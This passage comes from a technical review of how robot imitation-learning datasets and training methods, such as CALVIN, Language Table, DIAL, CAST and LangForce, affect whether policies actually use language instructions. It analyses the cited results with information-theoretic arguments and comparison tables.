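Later tests have a similar gap. Lian and colleagues (2026) used four SimplerEnv tasks, each with its own objects, so their policy's success rate with instructions is weak evidence of whether it would choose correctly between two possible tasks.

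The converted BridgeData V2 file averages only 2.3 episodes per distinct sentence, so the policy with instructions may have lowered its training loss by using unusual sentences to recall particular recordings. The higher loss of their vision-only policy therefore doesn't prove that the images left the task uncertain.

The clearest failure comes from mixing datasets. Xing and colleagues tested three OXE policies in 2025, and all three reached for RT-1's coke can instead of Bridge's spoon. The many tasks in each Bridge kitchen make the instruction useful to a policy there, but the policy can still use the image to tell Bridge from RT-1.

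### What DROID's own experiments show

Khazatsky and colleagues trained policies on 50 to 150 demonstrations of each of six test tasks, either alone or with data from DROID or OXE added. Adding DROID raised the average success rate by 22 percentage points over the next best option under familiar conditions, and by 17 points under changes such as new objects. For four of the tasks, each policy learned only one task in the test setting and received the same instruction in every trial. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from better movement and object recognition rather than better use of language.

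The other two tasks, closing a waffle maker and putting an object in a toaster oven, shared a policy. When the researchers added irrelevant objects around the waffle maker, only the policy trained with DROID consistently reached for it. The others seemed to mix up the two tasks. This is some evidence that DROID's varied tasks help a policy match a request to the right object, but each policy had at most ten trials, and the extra objects may have disrupted the other policies for purely visual reasons.

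Another experiment compared two subsets of 7,362 demonstrations each. One came from the 20 scenes with the most data, at about 368 demonstrations per scene, and the other was a random sample of the whole dataset, at about 13 per scene. The random sample led to better results under changed conditions, which is good evidence that more scenes make a policy more robust. But the researchers did not ask a policy to do several different tasks in the same scene, so the experiment doesn't show which subset would have taught a policy more about following instructions.

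### A requested task that a scene had never had

The strongest evidence for varied tasks comes from the original BridgeData experiments. Ebert and colleagues tested the robot on tasks it had practised only in other environments. In one test, the robot had to put a carrot on a plate in a toy sink, an environment for which the training data included ten other tasks. A policy that had learned to associate the sink with those tasks would have done one of them instead.

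Across the tasks tested this way, the policy succeeded in 44% of trials, compared with 30% when it was trained without any demonstrations from the target environment. Demonstrations of other tasks in the same place therefore helped, although they could have taught the policy to expect only those tasks. The policy succeeded in 40% of trials with the carrot but never managed to pick up a pan or put a spoon in a pot. Ebert and colleagues attribute both failures to a shortage of relevant data.

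In the LIBERO Object tests, by contrast, policies asked for an unfamiliar task usually went for the scene's original object. One likely reason is that each LIBERO Object scene had a single task in training, while the toy sink had ten. The comparison isn't controlled, since the networks, robots and tasks all differ. The BridgeData policy also received a task code instead of a sentence, so its success shows that it could combine a known task with a new place, but not that it understood words.

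## Play data, CALVIN and Language Table: many tasks recorded in one scene

Play data gives operators even more freedom than BridgeData V2, where they could choose their tasks. An operator controls a robot in one room for hours without an assigned task, opening a drawer, pressing a button or moving a block, and nobody resets the scene in between. Researchers later cut this continuous recording into short clips and label some of them with instructions. Every task starts in the same room, so an image of the room is little help in predicting what the robot will do next, and a policy needs some other input to determine the task.

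### Turning play into training examples

*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) presents a method that the CALVIN and Language Table projects later built on. The paper uses about seven hours of play from a simulated room containing a robot arm, a trash bin and a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, one loose block and three buttons for coloured lights.

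Their software first cuts the recording into windows of one to two seconds, which overlap so heavily that seven hours yield about ten million of them. It uses the last image of each window as a goal, so this step needs no annotators. Each window is a valid demonstration of how to reach its goal, whatever the operator intended, because the recorded movements did lead from the first image to the last.

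Annotators then labelled 10,000 randomly chosen windows. They watched each clip in a loop, next to its first and last frames, and typed one sentence to answer "How do I go from start to finish?" Lynch and Sermanet asked them to describe only the main actions, as they would when instructing another person. Many of the sentences describe useful tasks, such as "close the drawer". Others describe fragments of movement, such as "slightly close your hand", and one reads "do nothing".

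Finally, a single policy learns from both kinds of goal. One encoder turns a goal image into a short list of numbers, z, and another turns a sentence into a list of the same length. The policy π(a|v,z) receives z together with v, which here includes the arm's own position readings as well as the camera image. Training minimises the average of two losses,

−½ E[log π(a|v, f(v_end))] − ½ E[log π(a|v, g(ℓ))],

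where f encodes the window's final image v_end and g encodes the instruction ℓ. The first average covers all windows and the second only the labelled ones. In tests, the robot receives only sentences.

Besides how to move, the unlabelled windows may teach the policy to rely on z. In play, the current image seldom determines the next action, so the policy has to use z to predict what the operator did. Sentences reach the policy through the same z, so it could learn to rely on them too.

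Lynch and Sermanet put the labelled share at about 0.1%, or 10,000 clips out of ten million windows. Because the windows overlap, this understates how much of the recording the clips cover. At one to two seconds each, the clips would total 2.8 to 5.6 hours. If they fell at random on a seven-hour recording, they would cover between a third and just over half of it. The annotators therefore saw a large part of the play, and the method saves much less work than the 0.1% figure suggests.

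### Play compared with separate demonstrations

For a direct comparison, Lynch and Sermanet trained another policy on 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks. Operators had recorded the demonstrations one task at a time in the same room, and annotators described them the same way as the play clips. They total about 1.5 hours, so the researchers also trained a policy on 1.5 hours of play. They tested the policies on the 18 tasks individually and on 925 chains of four tasks, in which the robot received the next instruction only after completing the previous task. The score for chains is the average share of the four tasks completed.

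| Training data | How testers specified the task | Single tasks | Chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate demonstrations, 1.5 hours | Sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Play, 1.5 hours | Sentence | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| Play, 7 hours | Sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| Play, 7 hours, with a pretrained sentence encoder | Sentence | 74.1% | 61.8% |
| Play, 7 hours | Goal image | 66.4% | 53.0% |

With the same amount of recording, play data more than doubled the success rate. The policy given sentences did about as well as the one given goal images, which show the exact intended result.

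Both datasets cover many tasks in one room, so the room doesn't reveal the task, but the arm's starting position can. In a separate demonstration of opening the drawer, for example, the arm may already be near the drawer. If each of the 18 tasks had its own starting position, the first image would identify the task, even though the room alone leaves log₂ 18, or about 4.2, bits of uncertainty.

Lynch and Sermanet tested two kinds of starting position. When the arm started in the same position as in a demonstration, the policy trained on separate demonstrations did well on the first task of a chain but failed on later ones. When the arm started in a neutral position, this policy did much worse even on the first task, while the policy trained on play did only slightly worse. The success rates could mean that the policy trained on separate demonstrations used the arm's position to identify the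 task, or that it never learned how to reach the drawer from elsewhere.

The policies also differed in more than how operators recorded their data. The policy trained on separate demonstrations had 1,800 sentences, whereas the one trained on 1.5 hours of play appears to have kept all 10,000 labelled clips. Only the play policies were also trained on goal images. Applying that method to the separate demonstrations would have shown how much of the gain came from play itself. Still, poor vision alone cannot explain the gap, because it persisted when the networks received the exact positions of all objects instead of images (38.5% for separate demonstrations against 88.0% for play on single tasks, with 1.5 hours of data each).

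About 74% of the test instructions also occurred in the play data, so the main results mostly test familiar wording. To test unfamiliar wording, the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms absent from training, as in "retrieve the brick from the cupboard". The play policy succeeded on 37.6% of these instructions, and on 60.2% when it used the pretrained sentence encoder.

They then translated the instructions into 16 languages. The policy without the pretrained encoder couldn't interpret the translations but still succeeded in 27.9% of trials. If 18 tasks were requested equally often, a policy that ignored the instruction and completed one task per run would succeed in 5.6% of trials. But each run lasted up to eight seconds and counted as a success if the requested task happened at any point, so a policy that ignored the instruction could exceed 5.6% by completing several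 tasks per run.

### CALVIN: four rooms and chains of five instructions

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to four simulated environments, called A to D. Each has a robot arm and a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button for a green light, a switch for a light bulb and three coloured blocks. The environments differ in their textures and in the positions of the door, drawer, button and switch. Three people who knew nothing about the later tests recorded about six hours of play in each environment. Their only guideline was to explore without dropping objects from the table.

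Mees and colleagues crowdsourced more than 400 instructions for CALVIN's 34 tasks, about 12 per task, rather than asking annotators to describe individual clips. Software then compared the simulator's state at the beginning and end of a clip. If the drawer had moved out by at least 10 centimetres, for example, the software labelled the clip with an instruction for opening the drawer. If the software chose among that task's instructions without regard to the robot's movements, the wording adds no information about the action once the task is known, as assumed in the earlier bound on I(ℓ;a|v).

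About 20,000 clips have an instruction. Mees and colleagues give the labelled share as 1%, which roughly matches 20,000 labels for 2.4 million time steps. As with the earlier dataset, the labelled clips could cover much more than 1% of the recording. At one to two seconds each, they would total between a quarter and a half of the 24 hours, although some may overlap.

The task list gives a rough estimate of the scene entropy. When the drawer is closed and the three blocks lie separately on the desk, the robot can rotate or push each block to the left or right, lift any of them, open the drawer, slide the door and switch either light. That is 19 tasks, not counting stacking, or 4.2 bits if they are equally common. A vision-only policy that completes one task per run would then choose the right one about 5% of the time. All 34 tasks are possible in each of the four environments, so recognising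 the environment doesn't help a policy guess the task, as long as the operators did the tasks in similar proportions in each.

CALVIN's main test has 1,000 chains of five instructions, worded differently from those in the training data. The score is the average number of tasks the robot completes before its first failure. Mees and colleagues put the arm in a neutral position before each chain, for the same reason as Lynch and Sermanet. Within a chain, however, the arm starts each later task where it finished the previous one.

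CALVIN's baseline was a policy trained with Lynch and Sermanet's method. When trained and tested in environment D, it completed the first task in 48.9% of chains and all five in 0.08%. Its success depended strongly on the arm's initial position. In some trials it also confused the red and blue blocks, an error it could not have made in the earlier room, which had only one block.

### What mattered in HULC

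The next year, *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Mees, Hermann and Burgard, 2022) presented an improved policy called HULC. One part of HULC forms a general plan from the instruction and images from two cameras. Another carries out the plan using only the gripper camera, and produces small movements relative to the gripper's current position. The researchers changed one component at a time and retrained the policy. The table gives the average number of tasks completed per chain in environment D.

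| Version | Tasks completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Full HULC | 2.64 |
| With the arm's position readings as an extra input | 2.20 |
| Without training to match clips to sentences | 2.29 |
| With both cameras for choosing movements | 2.24 |
| With BERT, a general language model, as the sentence encoder | 2.03 |
| Without random shifts of the training images | 1.99 |
| Lynch and Sermanet's method with relative movements | 1.82 |
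| Lynch and Sermanet's method as in the CALVIN paper | 0.41 |

The largest improvement, from 0.41 to 1.82, came mostly from better control of the arm. The switch to relative movements probably accounts for much of it, although the researchers also applied the random image shifts to their baselines. Low scores on CALVIN therefore do not necessarily mean that a policy misunderstands instructions.

Two of the changes concern language directly. HULC is trained to make its features for a clip more similar to those of the clip's own sentence than to those of other sentences, which helps with instructions that differ only in the colour of a block. HULC also did better with sentence encoders that other researchers had tuned to give similar features to sentences with similar meanings. It scored 2.50 with one such encoder and 2.21 with the same encoder before tuning. The tuning probably helps because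 the test instructions are new paraphrases.

Adding the arm's position readings lowered the score, which Mees and colleagues attribute to the policy relying too much on the robot's initial position. The results for individual steps partly support this. On the first task, which starts from the neutral position, the readings lowered success by only 1.5 points. When the first task succeeded, the policy also completed the second in 78% of chains without the readings and 69% with them. A policy that treats the arm's position as a clue to the task would show this pattern. But removing the training that matches clips to sentences produced almost the same numbers, so the pattern doesn't establish the cause.

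### CALVIN scores in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work reports results in environment D for policies trained either on A, B and C or on all four environments. HULC scored 3.06 when trained on all four but only 0.67 when D was new. Current policies do far better when D is new. *SMILE* (2026), which makes robot movements smoother, reports a score of 4.42, just below the 4.44 it lists for DreamVLA, a policy from 2025. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026) reports 4.02 for a policy that uses only a fixed camera and completes all five tasks in 62.3% of chains. *EquiVLA* (2026) reports 4.03 with D included in training.

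| Policy | D absent from training | D included in training |
|---|---|---|
| HULC | 0.67 | 3.06 |
| *Action Intent as a Bridge* | 4.02 | not reported |
| *EquiVLA* | not reported | 4.03 |
| *SMILE* | 4.42 | not reported |
| DreamVLA | 4.44 | not reported |

These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the policies use different cameras and different numbers of past images. The number of test chains also varies. For instance, *From Abstraction to Instantiation* (2026) reports a score of 4.36 from 500 trials.

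If every task had the same chance of success, an average of 4.42 tasks per chain would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per task. A policy must use the instructions to do this well, because one that happened to complete the requested task 28% of the time, as in the test with translated instructions, would average only about 0.4 tasks per chain.

The remaining errors seem to involve movement more than language. In *SMILE*, smoother movements raised the scores of two policies, mostly on the later tasks of a chain. In *EquiVLA*, a network design that accounts for rotation raised the share of chains with all five tasks completed from 48.5% to 64.3%.

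### TacoPlay and Language Table: real robots

TacoPlay, a dataset in OXE, consists of play with a real robot, but Wanna and colleagues found in their audit that its instructions stayed close to a template. Letting an operator do different things in one scene therefore doesn't by itself lead to varied wording.

Language Table has far more varied instructions but a simpler robot task. Lynch, Wahid and colleagues describe its collection in *Interactive Language* (2022). A robot arm holds a short cylinder and slides it across a smooth board to push eight plastic blocks in four colours and six shapes. The arm moves only in two dimensions and can't lift or grasp anything.

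Ten operators used four such robots to record 16,400 sessions of about ten minutes each, or 2,700 hours. Unlike in pure play, the operators saw suggestions for what to build, such as a square made of blocks, which they could ignore. They didn't reset the board after each movement, and the researchers kept the mistakes in the data.

Annotators then watched a whole session and picked out 24 events. They marked where each one started and ended and described it as a command. Lynch and colleagues compared this method with labelling randomly chosen windows, as in the 2020 study, and with the instructions people gave the robot in tests.

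| Share of instructions that | Random windows | Events chosen by annotators | Instructions in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involve contact with a block | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Name a target object or place | 47% | 83% | 84% |
| Combine several actions | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |

Choosing the events made the labels much more like real requests. A random window often ends halfway through a push, so its annotator may see that a block moved a little to the left but not that it ended up next to the yellow star.

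The training data for the main experiments contained 299,000 labelled clips, averaging 5.8 seconds each, and 87,000 different sentences. The full release has 413,000 labelled clips from real robots and 181,000 from a simulator. Annotation took more people than recording, and 64 annotators had labelled only 18% of the recorded hours by the time training began.

Scene–task coupling must be weak in this dataset. Pushing one of eight blocks toward another gives 8 × 7 = 56 possible tasks, or 5.8 bits of entropy if they are equally common, and the robot can also push blocks to different parts of the board. Almost all of these tasks are possible in any arrangement, so a policy can't infer from the image which one was requested.

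Lynch and colleagues estimate that their policy succeeds with 93.5% of the 87,000 instructions. They tested 20 randomly chosen instructions ten times each and report a 95% confidence interval of ±3.4 points. That interval assumes 200 independent trials, but ten trials with the same instruction are unlikely to be independent. The published results for six instructions range from 80% to 100%, which suggests an interval closer to ±5 points. The success rate is still high, but the instructions came from the training data, so the test shows that the policy could follow familiar sentences with new arrangements of blocks and doesn't show whether it understood new sentences.

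In another experiment, a person guided the robot toward larger goals, such as arranging the blocks in a line. When the person could give a new instruction at any moment, the robot reached the goal in 85% of 60 trials. When the person had to choose all the instructions in advance, the rate was 25%. Lynch and colleagues designed the experiment to measure the value of live feedback, but the result also suggests that the policy responded to changes of instruction partway through a run, which the VLA policies trained on LIBERO Goal often failed to do. One likely reason is that a Language Table recording continues from one event to the next, so the end of any push can be the start of many others, whereas each LIBERO demonstration keeps the same instruction throughout. The comparison isn't controlled, though, and a robot can abandon a push more easily than it can put down a bottle.

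Language Table combines varied commands with a shared scene, but only for one kind of movement. "Nudge the yellow heart a bit right" and "place the red star above the blue cube" are different tasks, but both require the robot to push a block across a board with a cylinder. The dataset does not show that the same approach would work as well for tasks that need different grasps, tools or amounts of force.

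### The costs of recording in one place

The most obvious drawback is that these datasets contain few scenes. Lynch and Sermanet used one room, CALVIN has four, and Language Table has one type of board with the same eight blocks. This can severely limit how well a policy generalizes, as HULC's collapse in an unfamiliar environment shows. Current policies do far better, with a score of 4.42 reported in *SMILE*, but CALVIN's environment D has the same kinds of furniture and blocks as the others. A high score there doesn't show that a policy could follow instructions in a real kitchen.

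Operators also perform some tasks more often than others. Mees and colleagues note that tasks that depend on an earlier one, such as taking a block out of a drawer, are rarer in play. This imbalance lowers the scene entropy. Eight equally common tasks give 3 bits, but if one task accounts for 65% of the clips and the others for 5% each, the entropy is 1.9 bits. A policy that always did the common task would match 65% of the training clips, but it would succeed in 12.5% of trials if testers requested all eight tasks equally often.

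*RoboSeed* (2026) found that a policy that scored 3.6 on CALVIN was better at pushing blocks in one direction than in the other. It suggests checking whether the training data contain more examples of that direction, although the blocks' starting positions could also explain the difference. Assigning tasks at random, as BC-Z and DROID did, would prevent most of this imbalance in the data, but it would interrupt the operator.

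Hindsight annotation records what happened, which may not be what the operator intended. If an operator reaches for the drawer and knocks a block aside, CALVIN's software may label the clip as pushing the block. This does limited harm to imitation learning, because the movement did push the block and is a valid, if clumsy, example. A greater problem is that short clips often show only part of an action. An annotator who sees the gripper move to the right for a second can't tell that it was on its way to the door, so the label describes a movement that nobody is likely to request.

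Short clips can also begin too late for the instruction to matter. Suppose that opening a drawer takes 90 frames and that the image reveals the task after 40. A randomly placed 30-frame clip can start at any frame up to the 60th, so about a third of such clips start after the task is obvious. Even if the label on one of these clips is accurate, the policy can predict every movement without using it. For lifting, CALVIN's rules exclude the most extreme cases, because the gripper can't be touching the block in the first frame. But the gripper may still be right above the block, which rules out the drawer, the door and probably the other two blocks. Letting annotators choose the start of an event, as in Language Table, should help if they include the approach to the object as well as the contact, because the most useful clips for learning language begin while the arm could still go somewhere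 else.

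## Relabelling and retraining on existing datasets: DIAL, CAST and LangForce

Recording new demonstrations is slow, so researchers have tried to improve instruction following with existing recordings. DIAL writes new instructions for old recordings. CAST pairs recorded images with other tasks the robot could have done at that point and generates actions for those tasks. LangForce leaves the data alone and changes the training objective, as task scrubbing does.

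The information that an instruction adds about the action, I(ℓ;a|v) = H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ), shows how much each approach can achieve. The first term, H(a|v), depends only on the recordings, and new actions can raise it. Better instructions can lower the second term by describing more precisely what the robot did, but the information they add can't exceed H(a|v). A new objective changes neither term and affects only how well the policy uses the information in the data.

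### DIAL: matching sentences to recordings

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, started with 80,000 demonstrations that operators had recorded in an office kitchen in response to 551 structured commands. Crowd workers wrote two descriptions for each of 2,800 recordings (3.5%). They saw only the first and last image and wrote how someone should tell the robot to get from one to the other.

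The researchers used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a pretrained network that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. In each training step, the network receives B recordings and their descriptions, and learns which of the B² possible pairs belong together. After training, it scores 18,719 candidate sentences, some from the crowd workers and others from the language model GPT-3, against each of the 80,000 recordings. The sentences that best match a recording become new instructions for it.

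Xiao and colleagues compared two rules for how many sentences to keep for each recording. The first keeps the k best matches. A larger k covers more of what happened but adds more wrong descriptions. The second keeps only sentences to which the network assigns a probability of at least p. The second rule produced 128,422 labelled demonstrations with p = 0.1 and 38,516 with p = 0.3, so at the stricter setting more than half of the recordings got no new instruction.

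Xiao and colleagues trained policies with RT-1's network on the relabelled data and tested them on 60 new instructions, using more than 1,300 real-robot trials. Of these, 34 involved spatial relations ("raise the left most can"), 16 rephrased an original command, and 10 described tasks missing from the command list, such as moving an object away from the others. They report that DIAL improved performance on these instructions by over 41%. They also compared DIAL with methods that don't use the image, such as replacing words with synonyms.

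The image matters most when the original command is ambiguous. Suppose three identical cans stand in a row, the robot has picked up each equally often, and the command was always "pick coke can". That command leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of uncertainty about which can to reach for. Rephrasing it as "grab the cola" leaves just as much. "Pick up the left can" removes the uncertainty, but writing that label requires seeing the recording. The new labels split one task into three, and the instruction now accounts for differences between runs that the old command left unexplained.

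DIAL's labelling network receives only the first and last images, so it may not be able to distinguish pushing an object from carrying it. It also can't assign a description that isn't in the candidate list.

### Re-annotation with current vision-language models

Newer models can write the instructions themselves. In *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B write new instructions, giving it frames from each demonstration, the original instruction and a randomly chosen target word count. The number of distinct instructions in their robot data rose from 71,121 to 146,485, or from 22% to 46% of the total. They cite BC-Z, which has 104 instructions for 39,350 episodes, as an example of repetition.

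How much relabelling helps depends on the old labels. Some of the data came from owners of a low-cost robot arm, who had labelled their uploads "lerobot_test" or "Test run". Those labels didn't identify the task, so a real description adds that information. In BC-Z, the command already identified the task, so most of the new sentences are probably paraphrases. The random length alone makes two descriptions of the same task likely to differ, so the number of distinct instructions could double without any new tasks. Such paraphrases don't make the instruction more informative about the action.

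In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of varied wording separately from the effect of labelling shorter segments. Their method, TREAD, prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the steps of a task from the first image and the instruction. Gemini then uses the video to mark when each step starts and ends. Finally, it rewords each step using visible details, so that "pick up the blue coffee mug" might become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". TREAD split the 82 tasks in 570 LIBERO demonstrations into 146 shorter ones.

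The researchers then fine-tuned the policies π0-FAST, which has a pretrained vision-language model, and Octo, which does not. They tested both policies on reworded instructions in familiar scenes and on familiar instructions in scenes where those instructions had never appeared. The table shows the results for tasks with a single goal.

| Test | Policy | Original data | With segments | With reworded segments |
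|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | π0-FAST | 47% | 77% | 67% |
| Reworded instruction | Octo | 82% | 76% | 91% |
| New pairing of scene and instruction | π0-FAST | 28% | 31% | 34% |
| New pairing of scene and instruction | Octo | 7% | 27% | 22% |

Most of these differences are uncertain because the standard errors are as large as 20 points. On the test designed for rewording, it helped Octo but not π0-FAST. On new pairings, Octo's improvement came from the segments, and rewording them did not increase it.

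A segment label adds another task to the scene, but it doesn't necessarily make the instruction more informative. For example, "grasp the mug" and "put the mug on the plate" call for the same movement until the mug is grasped, when one run ends and the other continues. A label for an overlooked event is more useful if only some of the runs include that event.

| New label | New task in the scene | More information about the action |
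|---|---|---|
| "Grab the cola" for "pick coke can" | No | No |
| "Pick up the left can", with three cans in view | Yes | Yes, up to 1.6 bits |
| "Grasp the mug", for the start of "put the mug on the plate" | Yes | Not until the grasp is complete |
| "Push the towel aside", which happens in only some runs | Yes | Yes, it distinguishes those runs from the others |

### Longer descriptions

In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several sentences where most datasets have a short command. A vision-language model described each segment in four ways: the motion, the scene, the arm's pose, and the segment's purpose. The team trained π0.5-based policies on each type of description and tested them on 17 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365.

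With the ordinary short instructions, the average success rate was 44%. Motion descriptions raised it to 46%, and arm-pose descriptions lowered it to 38%. The effects varied widely between tasks. For example, motion descriptions raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38% to 75%. Picking the best instruction type for each task after seeing the results would give an average of 52%, but luck inflates this figure, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

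In practice, nobody knows in advance which type of description is best, so Kim and colleagues trained a small model, the "instructor", to choose a type and write the description. It takes the user's request and the first camera images as input, and its descriptions raised average success to 49%. The request is its only information about what the user wants, so it can't add information about which task to do. The gain must come from guidance on how to move, or from putting the request in a form that the policy can use more easily.

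Kim and colleagues also looked at which words two policies gave weight to while closing a toaster-oven door. The policy trained on short instructions gave almost no weight to the task description, while the one trained on motion descriptions gave weight to words such as "oven door" and "push". This example comes from step 42 of the run, when the image may already have shown which task was under way, so the example doesn't show what the policy used at the start.

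Descriptions of this kind are cheap. At the price that Kim and colleagues give, a million of them would cost about $1,100.

### CAST: adding tasks that the robot did not do

In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) add actions as well as sentences to the dataset. They developed the method mainly for wheeled robots, using recordings of indoor and outdoor drives that had no instructions.

A program cuts each drive where the robot's heading changes sharply and gives each piece a simple command: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes instructions for the whole drive, such as "move along the white wall", and removes those that conflict with the simple commands.

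The boundaries between pieces are the decision points. At each one, Gemini receives the image, the existing instructions and the simple command for what the robot did. It generates an alternative action the robot could have taken and the matching simple command. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the alternative might be going to a door on the left, with the command "turn left".

A separate network, the atomic policy, generates the movement by turning an image and a simple command into eight short steps. Because the program derived the commands from the movements, the two always match in the training data, which strongly encourages the policy to follow the command. It also learned obstacle avoidance from the real drives. The policy's output becomes an alternative ending that branches off from the recorded drive at the decision point.

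Finally, a VLA policy trains on the original and alternative endings together, so the same image appears with different instructions and actions. The finished dataset contains 16,000 drives with 65,000 ordinary instructions and 86,000 generated endings.

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound. If c is the simple command, then

I(ℓ;a|v) ≥ H(c|v) − H(c|ℓ,v).

This holds because the action determines the command, so the command can't contain more information about the instruction than the action does. If an image has four equally common instructions and each calls for a different command, the bound is 2 bits. If all four amount to "turn left", the bound is zero, so the alternative instructions must differ in how the robot moves.

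The bound does not measure whether the instructions are correct, so a wrong instruction that perfectly predicts its action in the data still counts as informative. Eleven judges rated 440 labels and found about 60% of the ordinary instructions and 70% of the counterfactual ones accurate. Typical errors were instructions that misdescribed the robot's path through the scene, and endings that would probably have led to a collision.

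### What CAST changed in navigation

The researchers tested 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials each. They compared CAST with the same VLA policy trained only on the ordinary instructions.

| Type of instruction | Ordinary instructions only | With CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
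| Move relative to something, such as left of a pole | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| All | 23 of 135 | 68 of 135 |

The individual results add up to a gain of 33 percentage points, although the paper reports 27. Two other comparisons suggest that the generated data caused most of the gain. When a vision-language model chose commands for the atomic policy during the drive, only 26 of 135 trials succeeded, so the atomic policy alone was not enough. A smaller network without a pretrained vision-language model succeeded in 44 trials after training on CAST data, nearly twice as many as the VLA policy trained without that data.

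The policy without CAST did better on one pair of instructions, against the overall trend. It passed a pillar on the left in all five trials and on the right in all five, while the CAST policy succeeded only once on each side. Glossop and colleagues describe the policy without CAST as largely ignoring language, but a policy that ignored the instruction couldn't have succeeded at both if the robot started in the same place for both requests.

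In CAST's daytime tests, the success rate fell from 63% to 37% when a person walked in front of the robot, because the robot often failed to return to its task after avoiding the person. Glossop and colleagues suggest two possible causes. CAST creates no images of what the robot would have seen after the alternative movement, and the policy reacts slowly.

### Why a robot arm is harder

A wheeled robot can go left instead of right with one short, imprecise movement. Moving an object to a plate instead of a pot takes many precise steps that end in contact, and no images exist for most of those steps because the arm never went there. A generated action can start the arm toward the plate, but the policy has to learn how to put an object down on it from other recordings.

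The atomic commands are also more demanding. A program can tell from a robot's heading that it turned left, but "pick up the corn" names an object, so the network that generates the movement must already connect words to things in the image. The new data is supposed to train that same ability. Glossop and colleagues used an existing policy trained on such commands for this step.

Replacing one object with another causes further problems, which *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) explains for generated test scenes. If another red object replaces a red mug, the description may fit two objects, the gripper may be unable to hold the new one, or the program that checks for success may no longer work.

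Glossop and colleagues generated 500,000 alternative instructions and actions for 60,000 Bridge recordings, then tested six tasks on a real arm. Without irrelevant objects in view, the policy trained with CAST succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the ordinarily trained policy in 32. With irrelevant objects, the individual results add up to 32 successes for CAST and 19 for ordinary training, although the paper gives the CAST total as 35.

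| Task, with irrelevant objects in view | Ordinary instructions only | With CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom in the pot | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mushroom on the cloth | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Mushroom on the plate | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

If all three destinations were in view each time, the results without CAST are what we would expect from a policy that always puts the mushroom on the plate, whatever the instruction. CAST spread the successes over the three tasks and raised the total from 8 to 14, but it halved the successes with the plate.

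### LangForce: two branches and a ratio

Lian and colleagues built LangForce on the policy they had used for their experiments without instructions. In that policy's language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. They added 64 learned tokens, called action queries, and passed only these to the network that generates the movements. The position of the queries in the input therefore determines what information they can contain.

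| Branch | Order of the input | What the queries can draw on | What the branch estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Image, queries, instruction | Image | p(a\|v) |
| Posterior | Image, instruction, queries | Image and instruction | π(a\|v,ℓ) |

Both branches learn to reproduce the recorded movements, with weights of 0.3 for the prior and 0.7 for the posterior. Errors in the prior branch's movements change only the movement network, so they don't push the vision-language model toward the shortcut. The robot uses only the posterior branch when it runs.

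The objective also rewards a large value of the ratio

log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v),

which by Bayes' rule equals log π(a|v,ℓ) − log p(a|v). It is positive when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than it was from the image alone. If the image leaves two instructions equally likely and the action settles which one it is, the ratio is 1 bit, with logarithms to base 2. Its average over the data is I(ℓ;a|v).

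If a scene always has the same instruction, p(ℓ|v) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The other term in the log ratio is also the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be positive, and the log ratio can't exceed 0. With ten equally likely instructions, it can reach 3.3 bits. The objective can therefore strengthen the use of language only in scenes that have more than one instruction in the data. Any improvement in other scenes must come from another effect of the training.

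The formula that Lian and colleagues use in training also differs from this ratio. For the first term, the language model predicts the instruction from the image and the prior branch's queries, which stand in for the action. But the network computes those queries from the image alone, so they add no information about the recorded action. An ideal predictor would do equally well with or without them, and the ratio would be zero even in a scene with ten tasks.

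Training also treats the second term as a constant, so that the model can't raise the ratio by getting worse at predicting instructions from images. But subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the ratio rewards only predicting the instruction from the image through the queries, which could just as well strengthen the link between scene and task.

### Where the improvement comes from

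LangForce raised the average success rate on the four SimplerEnv tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. Lian and colleagues also tested versions with only some of the changes.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 55.2% |
| With an added loss for predicting the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| With action queries only | 57.5% |
| With both branches but no ratio | 61.3% |
| With the ratio, but without training the prior branch on movements | 63.3% |
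| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

Of the 11.3 points gained, the queries account for 2.3, the two branches for 3.8 and the ratio for 5.2. Tripling the ratio's weight lowered success to 61.6%, about the same as without the ratio. Lian and colleagues compared these settings on the same four tasks used for the main result, so the 66.5% may be slightly optimistic.

The added loss in the second row helps test the alternative explanation that LangForce works by preventing the language model from forgetting. LangForce kept the ability to hold a text conversation, which the original policy lost. The policy with the added loss also stayed fairly fluent but hardly became more successful. However, it tended to answer ordinary questions with robot commands, so its language ability was not intact. It also lacked LangForce's queries and two branches, so comparing it with LangForce doesn't isolate the effect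 of the ratio.

SimplerEnv can't show how much of LangForce's gain came from better use of language, because each of its four tasks has its own objects. *InstructMove* (2026) points out that when only one target is feasible, a policy may do the same thing without an instruction. Language could still have contributed to the gain, because the simulated images differ from the training images, and a policy that can't recognise the task from the scene may get it from the instruction.

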